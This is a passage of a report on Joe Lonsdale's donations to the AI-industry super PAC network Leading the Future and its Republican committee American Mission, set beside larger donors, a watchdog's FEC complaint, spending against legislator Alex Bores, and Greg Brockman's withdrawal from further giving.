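Lonsdale also put money into the fight over state laws. Fortune (2025) named him as a supporter of the super PAC Leading the Future when it launched that August. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and this one planned to start in four states, including California. It says it supports candidates who want a national framework for AI, a phrase NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for blocking state laws.

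The contribution on record is $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, Inc. to American Mission, the Leading the Future network's committee for Republican candidates, rather than to Leading the Future itself. It appears in a filing of 30 January 2026, which Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, cites in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission. The group says Lonsdale appears to control the company. In the complaint, it accuses American Mission and its Democratic counterpart, Think Big, of hiding whom they paid, but makes no accusation against Lonsdale.

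Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, each gave the network $25 million, a hundred times as much as Lonsdale. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that covers the autumn of 2026, puts the total raised by the network's committees at $80.8 million, of which Lonsdale gave about 0.3 percent. It still shows only $250,000 in outside money for American Mission, so he had apparently given that committee nothing more. There is no evidence that he gave to the network's non-profit arm, Build American AI, though he could have done so without appearing in any filing.

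The network's largest target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws and was running for Congress. The network spent $8.2 million against him through Think Big, not through the committee that received Lonsdale's money.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI and a fellow donor of Lonsdale's, has since pulled back. He and his wife Anna had given $25 million between them to campaigns against regulation. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the same again and called the matter "so much of a distraction". The news came on 1 October, six days after Lonsdale complained in Austin about people at OpenAI who paid for campaigns in favour of regulation.
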